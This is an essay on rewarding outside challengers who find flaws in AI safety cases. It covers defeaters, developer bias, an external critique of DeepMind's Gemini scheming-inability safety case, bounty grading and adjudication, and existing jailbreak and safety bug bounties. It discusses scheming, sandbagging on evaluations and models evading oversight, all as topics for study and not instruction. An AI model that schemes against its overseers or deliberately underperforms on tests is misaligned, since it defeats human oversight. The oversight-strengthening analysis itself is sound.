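# Paying and crediting challengers who find flaws in AI safety claims

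## Safety claims, defeaters and the case for rewarding challenge

Developers of advanced AI systems now publish arguments that their systems are safe enough to train or release. The developer who writes such an argument is usually also the first to judge it. Bounties, prizes, fees, academic credit and grants are ways to get other people to look for its mistakes.

A safety claim is a developer's statement that an AI system, or a way of using it, is acceptably safe in a stated respect. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, or that monitoring would catch a model's attempt to copy itself elsewhere. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice is older than AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries,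 and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts six industries in the United Kingdom that present safety evidence this way.

A system that is "safe enough" may still carry some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the phrase interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", and Clymer and colleagues suggest that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use should fall below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Safety engineers also normally limit their claims to particular operating conditions and intended use, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, though AI developers often have to address deliberate misuse as well. So a critic who shows only that harm is conceivable, or that the system fails somewhere the developer never proposed to use it, has not yet shown that the case is wrong.

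### One claim and three ways to attack it

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot complete multi-day tasks unaided. This claim is the conclusion of the developer's argument. The evidence is that the model failed a set of test tasks, and the inference is that a model that fails those tasks would also fail real tasks lasting several days.

The developer and the model are invented, but the argument is a cut-down version of what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument: that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. (Their other three families are arguments that outside controls would stop the system, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.) In the full version, a red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) works out how the system or its users could cause a disaster, then designs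 proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to do. The system then fails these tasks, even after the developer has trained it further to succeed at them. The developer must also argue that this extra training would have brought out the ability if it were there, that the system will stay incapable while in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for. Outsiders are best placed to test this last step, which Clymer and colleagues concede could be hard to justify because no red team will think of everything.

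A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drones. One requirement in the safety case is that the aircraft can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and the multi-day claim is open to all three.

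An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The test gave the model too little time, so its failures tell us little about what it could do with several days. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The test tasks do not resemble real ones, so the model's failures, however genuine, need not carry over to real work. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion: someone sets the model a real multi-day task, leaves it alone, and it finishes. (The vocabulary is not settled. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the confidence placed in it.)

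These attacks damage the argument in different ways. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) follows a rule that a successful defeater leaves a step of the argument either unsupported or false. Under this rule, if a step is unsupported, so is everything above it, including the top claim. The complaint about time would leave the developer's claim unsupported. The model might still be incapable of multi-day work, and the developer could respond by rerunning the test with a longer limit. The demonstration shows that the claim is false, so rerunning the test would not help.

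Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse and calculated that being 95% sure of the whole requires being 99.3% sure of each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, if a critic lowers confidence in one component to 90% with the others unchanged, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues note that a case with several separate lines of support might hold up better.

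Not every doubt deserves attention. "The test might not generalise" is true of any test. Gohar and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers on how engineers record defeaters, ask for a stated rationale and a stated scope. A challenge needs a rationale before anyone can evaluate or rebut it, and a scope before anyone can show it to be mistaken. A substantiated defeater has enough evidence or reasoning behind it for a judge to accept it under published rules. It is a material flaw if it should also change the claim, the evidence required or the decision based on them.

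### Why developers misjudge their own cases

Long describes safety assurance as a designer convincing themselves, and then others, that a system is acceptably safe. This is a fair description, but it also shows why the process can go wrong. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, which is psychologists' term for thinking influenced by a motive. That motive can be to get the right answer, whatever it is, or to reach a particular one. People with the second motive look for ways to reach the answer they want, and a team writing a safety case for its own product wants to conclude that the product is safe.

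None of this requires dishonesty. In the multi-day test, somebody had to choose the tasks and the time limit, and each choice had several defensible options. The model failed, as the team hoped, so nobody asked whether three more hours would have changed the outcome. If it had passed, the team would have checked for a leaked answer or a scoring error. Barrett and colleagues have the same worry about cyber tests, where confirmation bias (the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs) could lead a developer to pick tasks that are unlikely to draw out the dangerous skill.

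The psychology of motivated reasoning is well established, but Barrett and colleagues apply it to AI developers by analogy and do not measure its effect on any actual safety case. They also asked fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, how likely various possible defeaters were. On average, the copies gave a 66% chance that evaluators bias their tasks under pressure. This figure deserves little weight because it is only a language model's estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby report that some consider confirmation bias endemic in assurance cases, but this is expert opinion rather than measurement.

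David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company was rushing from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). This is one former employee's account, but he had the relevant job. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add that developers increasingly generate documents with AI, so a safety case can read coherently when nobody involved really understands the system. An outside reader with time to spare helps with haste and this lack of understanding, as well as with bias.

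As a remedy, Barrett, Fox and colleagues favour letting the developer argue for safety as strongly as it can, rather than expecting it to be neutral, and appointing opponents to find the gaps. The safety team first attacks its own argument, then colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation do, then third parties, and the team revises the case after each round. The process is modelled on a courtroom, where defence and prosecution each argue one side. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that regulators and companies review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and so put AI systems on trial.

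The best available practical example comes from missile defence, where an external review found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one participant's account of a single case, but it describes the kind of error we would very much want an outsider to find.

In the courtroom comparison, Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially. That can happen only if the sides are roughly equally equipped. A prosecutor has a salary, legal powers to obtain evidence and a judge who must hear the argument, but an outside critic of an AI safety case may have none of these.

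### Who checks safety cases in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally rise to the level of safety cases, but it called this an "aspirational north star" and said it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The company invited feedback from the community. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) pointed out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

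Under this plan, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Having three vetoes is better than having one, but all three belong to employees of the company that wants to do the run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thought that full adoption would put developers far ahead of current practice. He would also have given vetoes to board members and technical staff, and he doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

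OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under Google DeepMind's plans, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the response to a worrying test result likewise goes to the company's own councils.

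Some outsiders do get access. In October, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, three weeks after the company had tightened its security and resumed reinforcement learning. The brief news report, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026), does not give their severity. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for work it described as complementing its safety cases. Apollo is to place six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that the company could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

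The terms, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz still judged the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI also picked the four, and a critic it did not pick has much less to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in August that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for the models they sell, although Google DeepMind has published one on scheming that outsiders have reviewed.

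The latest proposals would make such arguments more common. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards under which developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, as InfoCom reported on 1 December in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments might play. They prefer to base the thresholds on a measure of how well a model predicts text, but third parties cannot verify the values OpenAI has published for its own models because those values come from internal code.

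### Why too few people do this for nothing

Volunteers are unlikely to fill the gap. To produce the rebutting defeater in the multi-day example, a challenger (the person or organisation that looks for flaws) would have to get access to the model, pay for days of computing, set up a realistic task and document the run well enough to convince a sceptic. If it works, the developer's customers, regulators, rival developers and anyone the model might have harmed all learn something. None of them owes the challenger anything, and the challenger cannot charge them for the result once it is public. Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good, and expect people to supply too little of it.

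Let *c* be the cost of a search, *p* the chance that it finds a flaw, *B* the value of that finding to everyone and *b* the part of that value that reaches the challenger. The search is worth doing if *pB* > *c*, but an unpaid, self-interested challenger will do it only if *pb* > *c*. Suppose a $20,000 search has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw, and exposing it is worth $5 million to the public. The search's expected public value is $500,000. If the challenger would gain only $5,000 in later consulting work from finding the flaw, the search's expected value to them is $500, which is less than it costs, so a self-interested challenger won't do it.

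People do criticise AI companies without being paid, out of conviction, rivalry or the pleasure of being right, but unpaid criticism will tend to be the kind that takes little effort. Anyone who can read the test report can object to its time limit. Showing that the tasks are unrealistic takes money, access and someone who knows the real work. Volunteers are therefore least likely to supply the most decisive evidence.

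Developers have some reason to pay for criticism of their own safety claims, since a hidden flaw may hurt them later, and a few AI companies already offer bounties. However, a developer bears only part of the harm from a false safety claim and most of the cost of a delayed launch. It is therefore likely to pay less to learn of a flaw than the knowledge is worth to the public, and in the week before a release it may prefer not to know.

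There are five main ways to close the gap between *b* and *B*. A bounty is a payment that the challenger receives only if an adjudicator, whoever rules on submissions, accepts the flaw. A prize goes to the best entries in a contest. A reading fee pays for reviewing, whether or not the reviewer finds anything. Academic credit means publications, citations and professional standing. Independent funding supports critics with money that the developer under review does not control. Bounties and prizes raise the reward for success, but the challenger still bears the risk of finding nothing. Reading fees cover *c*, as independent funding can, which shifts that risk to the payer. Academic credit could do either, depending on whether journals and employers value a careful search that found nothing.

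## Defining a payable flaw and choosing who rules on it

An adjudicator has to accept a flaw before anyone can collect a bounty for it. With software, this is usually straightforward. A researcher who thinks a website leaks passwords sends the company the steps that make it leak, and an engineer confirms the leak by repeating them. The two may still disagree about how bad it is.

A few flaws in safety claims are like this. If a challenger gets the model in the multi-day example to finish a real multi-day task, a judge can check the record of the run. But no automatic check can settle an objection that the test tasks do not resemble real work. The judge has to decide whether the differences bear on the claim and, if so, how far they should lower confidence in it. Two competent judges can reasonably disagree on both points.

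### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

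DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and the circumstances it is running in). It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause that harm.

After some background reading on safety cases, each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's. The reviewers noticed many of the problems at this stage, especially those with the most experience of AI testing and safety assurance. The team then checked what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support. Two members each took half of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step and criticised the other's list. The team also drew its own model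 of the deployed system, worked out for itself how the system could cause disaster, assessed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias towards showing that it was.

They ended up with twenty defeaters, and marked ten of them as doubts DeepMind had already raised itself.

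The reviewers' most basic complaint is that DeepMind states its main claim inconsistently. Its diagram of the argument says the model couldn't cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". In the text, DeepMind argues only about harm through scheming in internal use, and in the abstract it uses the softer phrase "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, a hundred or more deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

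They also argued that a model could do harm with only one of these abilities. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could do harm if somebody put the relevant facts in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their controls, or act openly with their approval. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

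DeepMind had set the bar for stealth at top human level on the ground that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. Its diagram lists threat modelling and examples as support for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. They offered two counterexamples in which people caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

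Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's case. The tests mainly examined the bare model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' description of the deployed system (others include memory, tools and monitors). DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

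To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, this is the ratio *P*(*E*|*C*) / *P*(*E*|not *C*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness fails the configuration-file tests 95% of the time, and that a model with it fails 60% of the time because it is clumsy with tools. The ratio is about 1.6, so someone who was 50% sure that the model lacked situational awareness should be only 61% sure after seeing it fail.

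The reviewers declined to publish probabilities because the tests overlap and the numbers would be highly subjective. They instead reported moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviours DeepMind had tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. The team was also inconsistent, describing two of the stealth tests as nearly uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind in another.

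DeepMind had little chance to answer. It clarified the intent of the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the paper includes no replies from DeepMind to individual defeaters. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they applied deployment standards. DeepMind could reasonably object to that, and could also point out that one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored Assurance 2.0, the framework the team measured DeepMind's work against.

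### What the rules have to settle

The mismatch between DeepMind's diagram and its text would cause trouble in a paid scheme, because a challenger could refute the claim in the diagram and the developer could reply that only the text counted. Something similar happened in 2021, when the American businessman Mike Lindell offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that his data did not come from the 2020 presidential election. He had promised "packet captures", or recordings of internet traffic. Robert Zeidman, a software developer, examined the eleven files that contestants received and reported that they contained no packet data and nothing related to the election.

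The official rules, as quoted in the appeals court's opinion, *Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC* (Loken, 2025), required contestants to prove to "a 100% degree of certainty" that the data did not reflect "information related to" the election. The rules did not require packet captures. Arbitrators read the rules in light of Lindell's publicity and awarded Zeidman the money. The appeals court reversed the result because the arbitrators had added a requirement that was not in the contract.

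Whoever runs a bounty should publish the exact claim open to challenge in one sentence, define its terms, and specify the model version, tools, setting and period it covers. That sentence should take precedence if the press release or diagrams conflict with it.

Challengers also need the evidence. The DeepMind reviewers ask developers for the full design of each test, including prompts, tools and pass marks, along with sample logs and the argument linking the results to the claim. If security prevents publication, they want the developer to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A bounty scheme also needs a rule for when the developer answers a submission with evidence the challenger could not have seen. If the objection was sound on the published record, it seems fair to pay for it, since the published case did need more evidence.

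**The standard of proof** should be well below Lindell's 100%, which no argument about the real world can reach. "More likely than not" is a reasonable place to start. A challenger who claims that the conclusion is false should supply a demonstration that others can repeat. A challenger who attacks an inference should name a specific difference between the test and real use, and give a reason to expect it to change the result. For example, "the tests are unrealistic" would fail, but "the tests covered single sessions, and the deployed system remembers earlier ones" would pass if it were true and the challenger could explain why memory matters. The challenger should not also have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the developer is the one who claimed it was safe.

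**Severity** needs grades, and an invented pay schedule will serve for the examples that follow:

| Grade | Effect of the flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Defeats the main claim | $250,000 |
| B | Forces a narrower claim or new evidence | $25,000 |
| C | Affects only wording or documentation | Credit, no money |

Grades A and B are material flaws, and Grade C is not. Graded payments have worked on a small scale. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, by Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), describes how five reviewers searched a psychology manuscript for errors and filed 107 reports. An outside arbiter read the reports and the authors' responses and recognised 18 distinct critical issues. He valued major issues that might invalidate an inference at $100, minor problems of computational reproducibility at $20, and other easily resolved points at $10. The total of $660 went to charity. A different grade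 would have changed the donation for an issue by at most $90. The difference between Grade B and Grade A is $225,000, which gives people much more reason to dispute a grade.

Which flaws earn Grade A therefore depends largely on what "defeats" means. Under the rule that Barrett, Fox and colleagues follow, one unsupported step leaves the main claim unsupported. If that were also enough for Grade A, almost any sound objection to a necessary step would earn $250,000. It would be better to reserve Grade A for flaws that leave the developer with no claim strong enough for the decision it wants to make. In the multi-day example, the demonstration would earn an A. The complaint about the time limit would earn a B because the developer can rerun the test. If the model then succeeds with more time, the challenger has a good case for being paid the difference between the two awards.

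Barrett, Fox and colleagues also propose that developers decide which defeaters to tackle first by considering each one's effect on confidence in the main claim, its effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that it will hold up, and the effort of resolving it. An adjudicator could use the two effects to set severity. Effort is a poorer guide, since a flaw that takes an afternoon to fix could still have led a developer to deploy an unsafe model.

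**Flaws the developer has already listed** make up half of the DeepMind list. Never paying for them would let a developer protect itself by putting every doubt it can think of in a limitations section, but always paying would lead challengers to copy out that section and submit it. A middle course is to pay when the challenger adds something that should change how the developer treats the doubt. According to the reviewers, DeepMind had neither estimated the risk from the defeaters it listed nor explained why that risk was acceptable, so challengers had plenty to add. Deciding whether a doubt is already on the list can also take judgement. For example, the reviewers present the arbitrariness of a pass mark as a new defeater, yet elsewhere they quote DeepMind's description of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

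**Duplicates** are harder to spot in arguments than in code, where two reports of one bug usually lead to the same faulty lines. At least three of the twenty DeepMind defeaters rest on the idea that a model's surroundings could supply the awareness it lacks. The first involves information in the prompt, the second leaked credentials or overly broad access, and the third software that combines harmless steps into a harmful sequence. One workable test is whether the same repair would answer all three. If so, they count as one flaw, and the first person to submit it is paid. The test also helps against challengers who split one objection into several.

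### Grading the DeepMind findings

Suppose the reviewers had submitted five of their findings under this schedule, and two judges, one generous and one strict, had graded them.

| Finding | Generous judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim is broader than the argument for it | B | C |
| One of the two abilities may be enough for severe harm | A | B |
| Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm | A | Rejected |
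| Nine of eleven situational-awareness tests are alike | B | Rejected as already listed |
| The model may have sandbagged | A | Rejected as already listed |

The generous judge would award $800,000 and the strict judge $25,000, though neither is unreasonable. If the rules allow the main claim to be defeated only once, the generous total falls to $300,000.

The generous judge is right to call this a B. The strict judge sees the broad main claim as a drafting slip that a few more words in the diagram would fix, since the text keeps coming back to scheming. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad claim deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. DeepMind would therefore have to give up that claim or argue for it separately.

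On the two abilities, the strict judge notes that DeepMind tested for both and could claim that the model lacks both without running anything new, so even a B is slightly too high. The generous judge replies that each set of tests would then have to support the argument on its own, and that the reviewers found only weak support from either. The repair would therefore be hard to believe, even though it is easy to write. The judges' rulings here depend almost entirely on how much weight they give the tests.

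The oversight finding looks like the most concrete of the five, but its examples, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, were accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning was about people who try to sabotage the company and get caught. Knight Capital's $460 million loss also falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Still, DeepMind's premise as written makes no exception for accidents, CrowdStrike does clear the threshold, and DeepMind had offered hardly any evidence for the premise. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues later reused the DeepMind case in a safety case for a fictional robotics company, they withdrew the inherited justification for relying on oversight. This is some evidence that the flaw matters in practice, though the two teams have the same lead author. A grade of B seems about right, because the premise needs evidence but the examples do not show that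 saboteurs would get through.

The last two findings depend on the rule about listed flaws. DeepMind had conceded that its situational-awareness tests might be too specific. The reviewers turned this worry into a count that anyone can check, which deserves a B under the middle course. Sandbagging is harder to grade. If a model may have failed on purpose, its failures cannot show that it lacks the ability, and this endangers the whole case. But the reviewers showed only that DeepMind had no answer to this possibility, not that it had happened.

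One of their objections would be hard to fit into any payment schedule. They argue that testing a model's behaviour from outside cannot demonstrate the failure rates, around one in a billion, that safety engineers typically want from systems capable of severe harm. If this is correct, it counts against every safety case that relies mainly on such tests, and a challenger could collect $250,000 from one developer after another by submitting the same two-page objection. Excluding objections to a whole method would prevent this, but then nobody would be paid for finding what might be the most important flaw. The organisers could instead pay for such an objection once, publish the ruling and expect later safety cases to answer the objection.

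### Who should rule

A developer that judges submissions itself knows the system, can look at confidential evidence and can rule within days. But it also has a strong reason to reject them. Accepting a Grade A flaw would cost it $250,000 and perhaps delay a launch, which could cost far more, so the conflict of interest would remain even if somebody else paid the bounty. Even a developer acting in good faith would judge the objection with the same motivated reasoning it brought to the safety case.

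Lindell's contest had this conflict in an extreme form. His company chose all three judges, who turned Zeidman down. Fortune (2024) reported that the judges included one of Lindell's attorneys. The rules also let the company settle any ambiguity at its sole discretion.

The developer and outside researchers might each name one member of a mixed panel and agree on a chair. The developer's nominee can explain when an objection misunderstands the system, and the outside researchers' nominee can tell when that explanation is an excuse. But if the two nominees always vote for their own side, the chair decides everything. The Red Team Challenge used a single arbiter, Ruben Arslan, whom one of the manuscript's authors had picked. Arslan explained in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020) that the author chose him partly because he had been sceptical of the author's research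 plans at a conference. A developer that appoints a known sceptic gives up much of the advantage of choosing the arbiter, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's goodwill for such an appointment.

An independent body appointed by neither side has the least incentive to favor one of them, but it also has the most to learn about the case. Six people needed four person-months to review DeepMind's case, and an adjudicator new to a case would have to do some of the same work before ruling on any objection. An adjudicator who is independent of the developer also may not be neutral on every question. If the reviewers of DeepMind's case had been the adjudicators, Bloomfield would have been ruling on compliance with his own framework.

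These arrangements can be combined by letting the developer accept submissions but not finally reject them. Outsiders can generally believe a developer that concedes a serious flaw in its own safety case, because the concession goes against its interest (collusion aside). If the developer refuses a submission or lowers the grade, the challenger can appeal to an independent panel, which also sees any confidential evidence. The panel then spends its time only on contested cases.

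The panel should give written reasons that identify the claim under attack, the evidence it considered and what would have changed the grade. The developer can then see what to repair, and later challengers can see what qualifies as a Grade B. After a few dozen rulings, the grades given by generous and strict judges ought to differ less. If the details are dangerous, the panel can publish the grade with a redacted explanation.

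Either side should be able to appeal, but an appeal cannot fix badly drafted rules. Zeidman won unanimously before neutral arbitrators, but the appeals court then held the arbitrators to the wording that Lindell's company had written, "Fair or not", in Loken's words. The grounds for overturning such awards also vary within the United States. According to the law firm Fredrikson, six federal appeals courts will review an award for arbitrators' "manifest disregard" for the law, and three will not. The Supreme Court declined Zeidman's case in January 2026. Law & Crime's *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'* reports that a district judge has since sent the case back to the original arbitrators, because the wording can reasonably be read in more than one way.

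An AI developer may release a dozen models in the time that Zeidman has spent in litigation, so appeals in a bounty scheme should have deadlines measured in days. They should go to people who did not make the original ruling and be limited to a few grounds, such as a misreading of the claim, a failure to consider evidence or an undisclosed interest. If a panel has found a Grade A flaw, the rules should bar the developer from relying on the claim while an appeal is pending. Otherwise the developer could file an appeal and launch the model before the appeal was heard.

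## Bounties and prizes already offered for AI flaws

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already pay outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. Nearly all of the money goes to people who make a system misbehave. A judge can see the misbehaviour directly, so these programmes avoid most of the disputes that the DeepMind findings would cause. But they leave most of a safety case unexamined.

### From bias bounties to safety bounties

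Software companies have long paid for reports of security holes. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed that AI developers also try "bias and safety bounties", which would pay for evidence that a system was unfair or dangerous. Outsiders had few ways to check developers' claims about their own systems, and bounties would give more people a reason to look for flaws.

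Twitter ran an early bounty trial in 2021 with DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. It published the code that cropped users' photographs and asked entrants to show what harm the code could do. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the top prize of $3,500 by showing that it favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Twitter risked little by running the trial, because it had already published its own findings of bias in the code and begun to phase out automatic cropping.

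In 2022, OpenAI ran a ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded twenty prizes of $500 in credit for using its models. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, reports one researcher's opinion that none of the entries taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would next time ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples of one specific problem. OpenAI has not released the entries, so outsiders cannot check this opinion.

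OpenAI's 2023 bounty for ordinary security bugs excluded model safety. The company's reason, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*, was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its 2024 rules still offered no money for reports about model behaviour, though in rare cases the company might reward academic work on model safety.

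Rethink Priorities thought safety bounties were worth trying and ranked three designs. In its favourite, an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous capabilities, and members of the public would win up to $1 million for showing that a publicly available model had one. The second design comes closest to paying for an argument and has the smallest prize. A developer's expert panel would pay up to $10,000 to anyone who convinced it that a problem deserved resources. In the third, trusted bug hunters would get special access to private systems and could earn up to $100,000.

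The study predicted that, in the long run, bounties would help AI less than they had helped cybersecurity, because developers can't fix a model as quickly as a faulty line of code. It also warned that, as models become more capable, having thousands of people try to draw out dangerous behaviour might do more harm than good.

Researchers who found a flaw in an AI system often had nowhere to report it and could lose their accounts or face legal threats for having looked. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a shared channel for sending reports to every company they might concern, since a flaw in one developer's model often turns up in others. Bounties could be added to these measures, but challengers need the legal protection whether or not anyone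 offers money.

### What the developers pay for now

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI (2026) lists three kinds of problem that qualify for payment: harmful actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) are out of scope. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI thus no longer excludes all safety issues, but it still prefers those that resemble ordinary bugs.

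In August 2024, Anthropic announced payments of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported at the time that no technology company had a formal process for rewarding such findings. That was slightly too strong, since Anthropic wrote that it already ran an invitation-only scheme for safety issues in its public models.

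The main programmes now compare as follows.

| Programme | What earns money | Who can enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | Approved applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions | Approved applicants | $35,000 |
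| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models, some other security problems | Public | $20,000 |

The first figure comes from the technology news site DIGIT. The account of Google's terms comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. Neither Google nor OpenAI's public programme pays people for getting a model to produce forbidden content. The critic thinks both should pay when that content is dangerous information.

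Rewards for jailbreaks have been rising. Anthropic raised its limit from $15,000 to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*), and it is now $35,000. OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Rewards for security bugs can still be far higher. In November, OpenAI raised the most a security researcher can earn for one exceptional finding to $172,000 including bonuses, about 23 times the maximum in its public safety programme (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

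The two biology programmes also require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which preceded the current scheme, covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications.

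Developers have a good reason to hide a working technique for extracting weapons information. That reason is weaker once the developer has blocked the technique, and it hardly applies to the fact that somebody succeeded. A challenger under these terms could find that a published safety claim is false and be unable to tell anyone who relies on it, so developers could use such agreements to buy silence.

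Little is known about what the programmes pay. A few days after OpenAI's public safety programme opened, DIGIT counted two rewards averaging $500. By June, the critique reported a total of six rewards and an average of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. If the first two are among the six and the rest were each $250, the programme had paid out about $2,000. The critique dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI opened it to the public only in March 2026, so the six rewards may reflect about three months of public searching rather than a year.

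The critic favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was reading its rules narrowly to save money. The six rewards alone don't show which explanation is right. A list of rejected reports with reasons would help, but OpenAI does not publish one.

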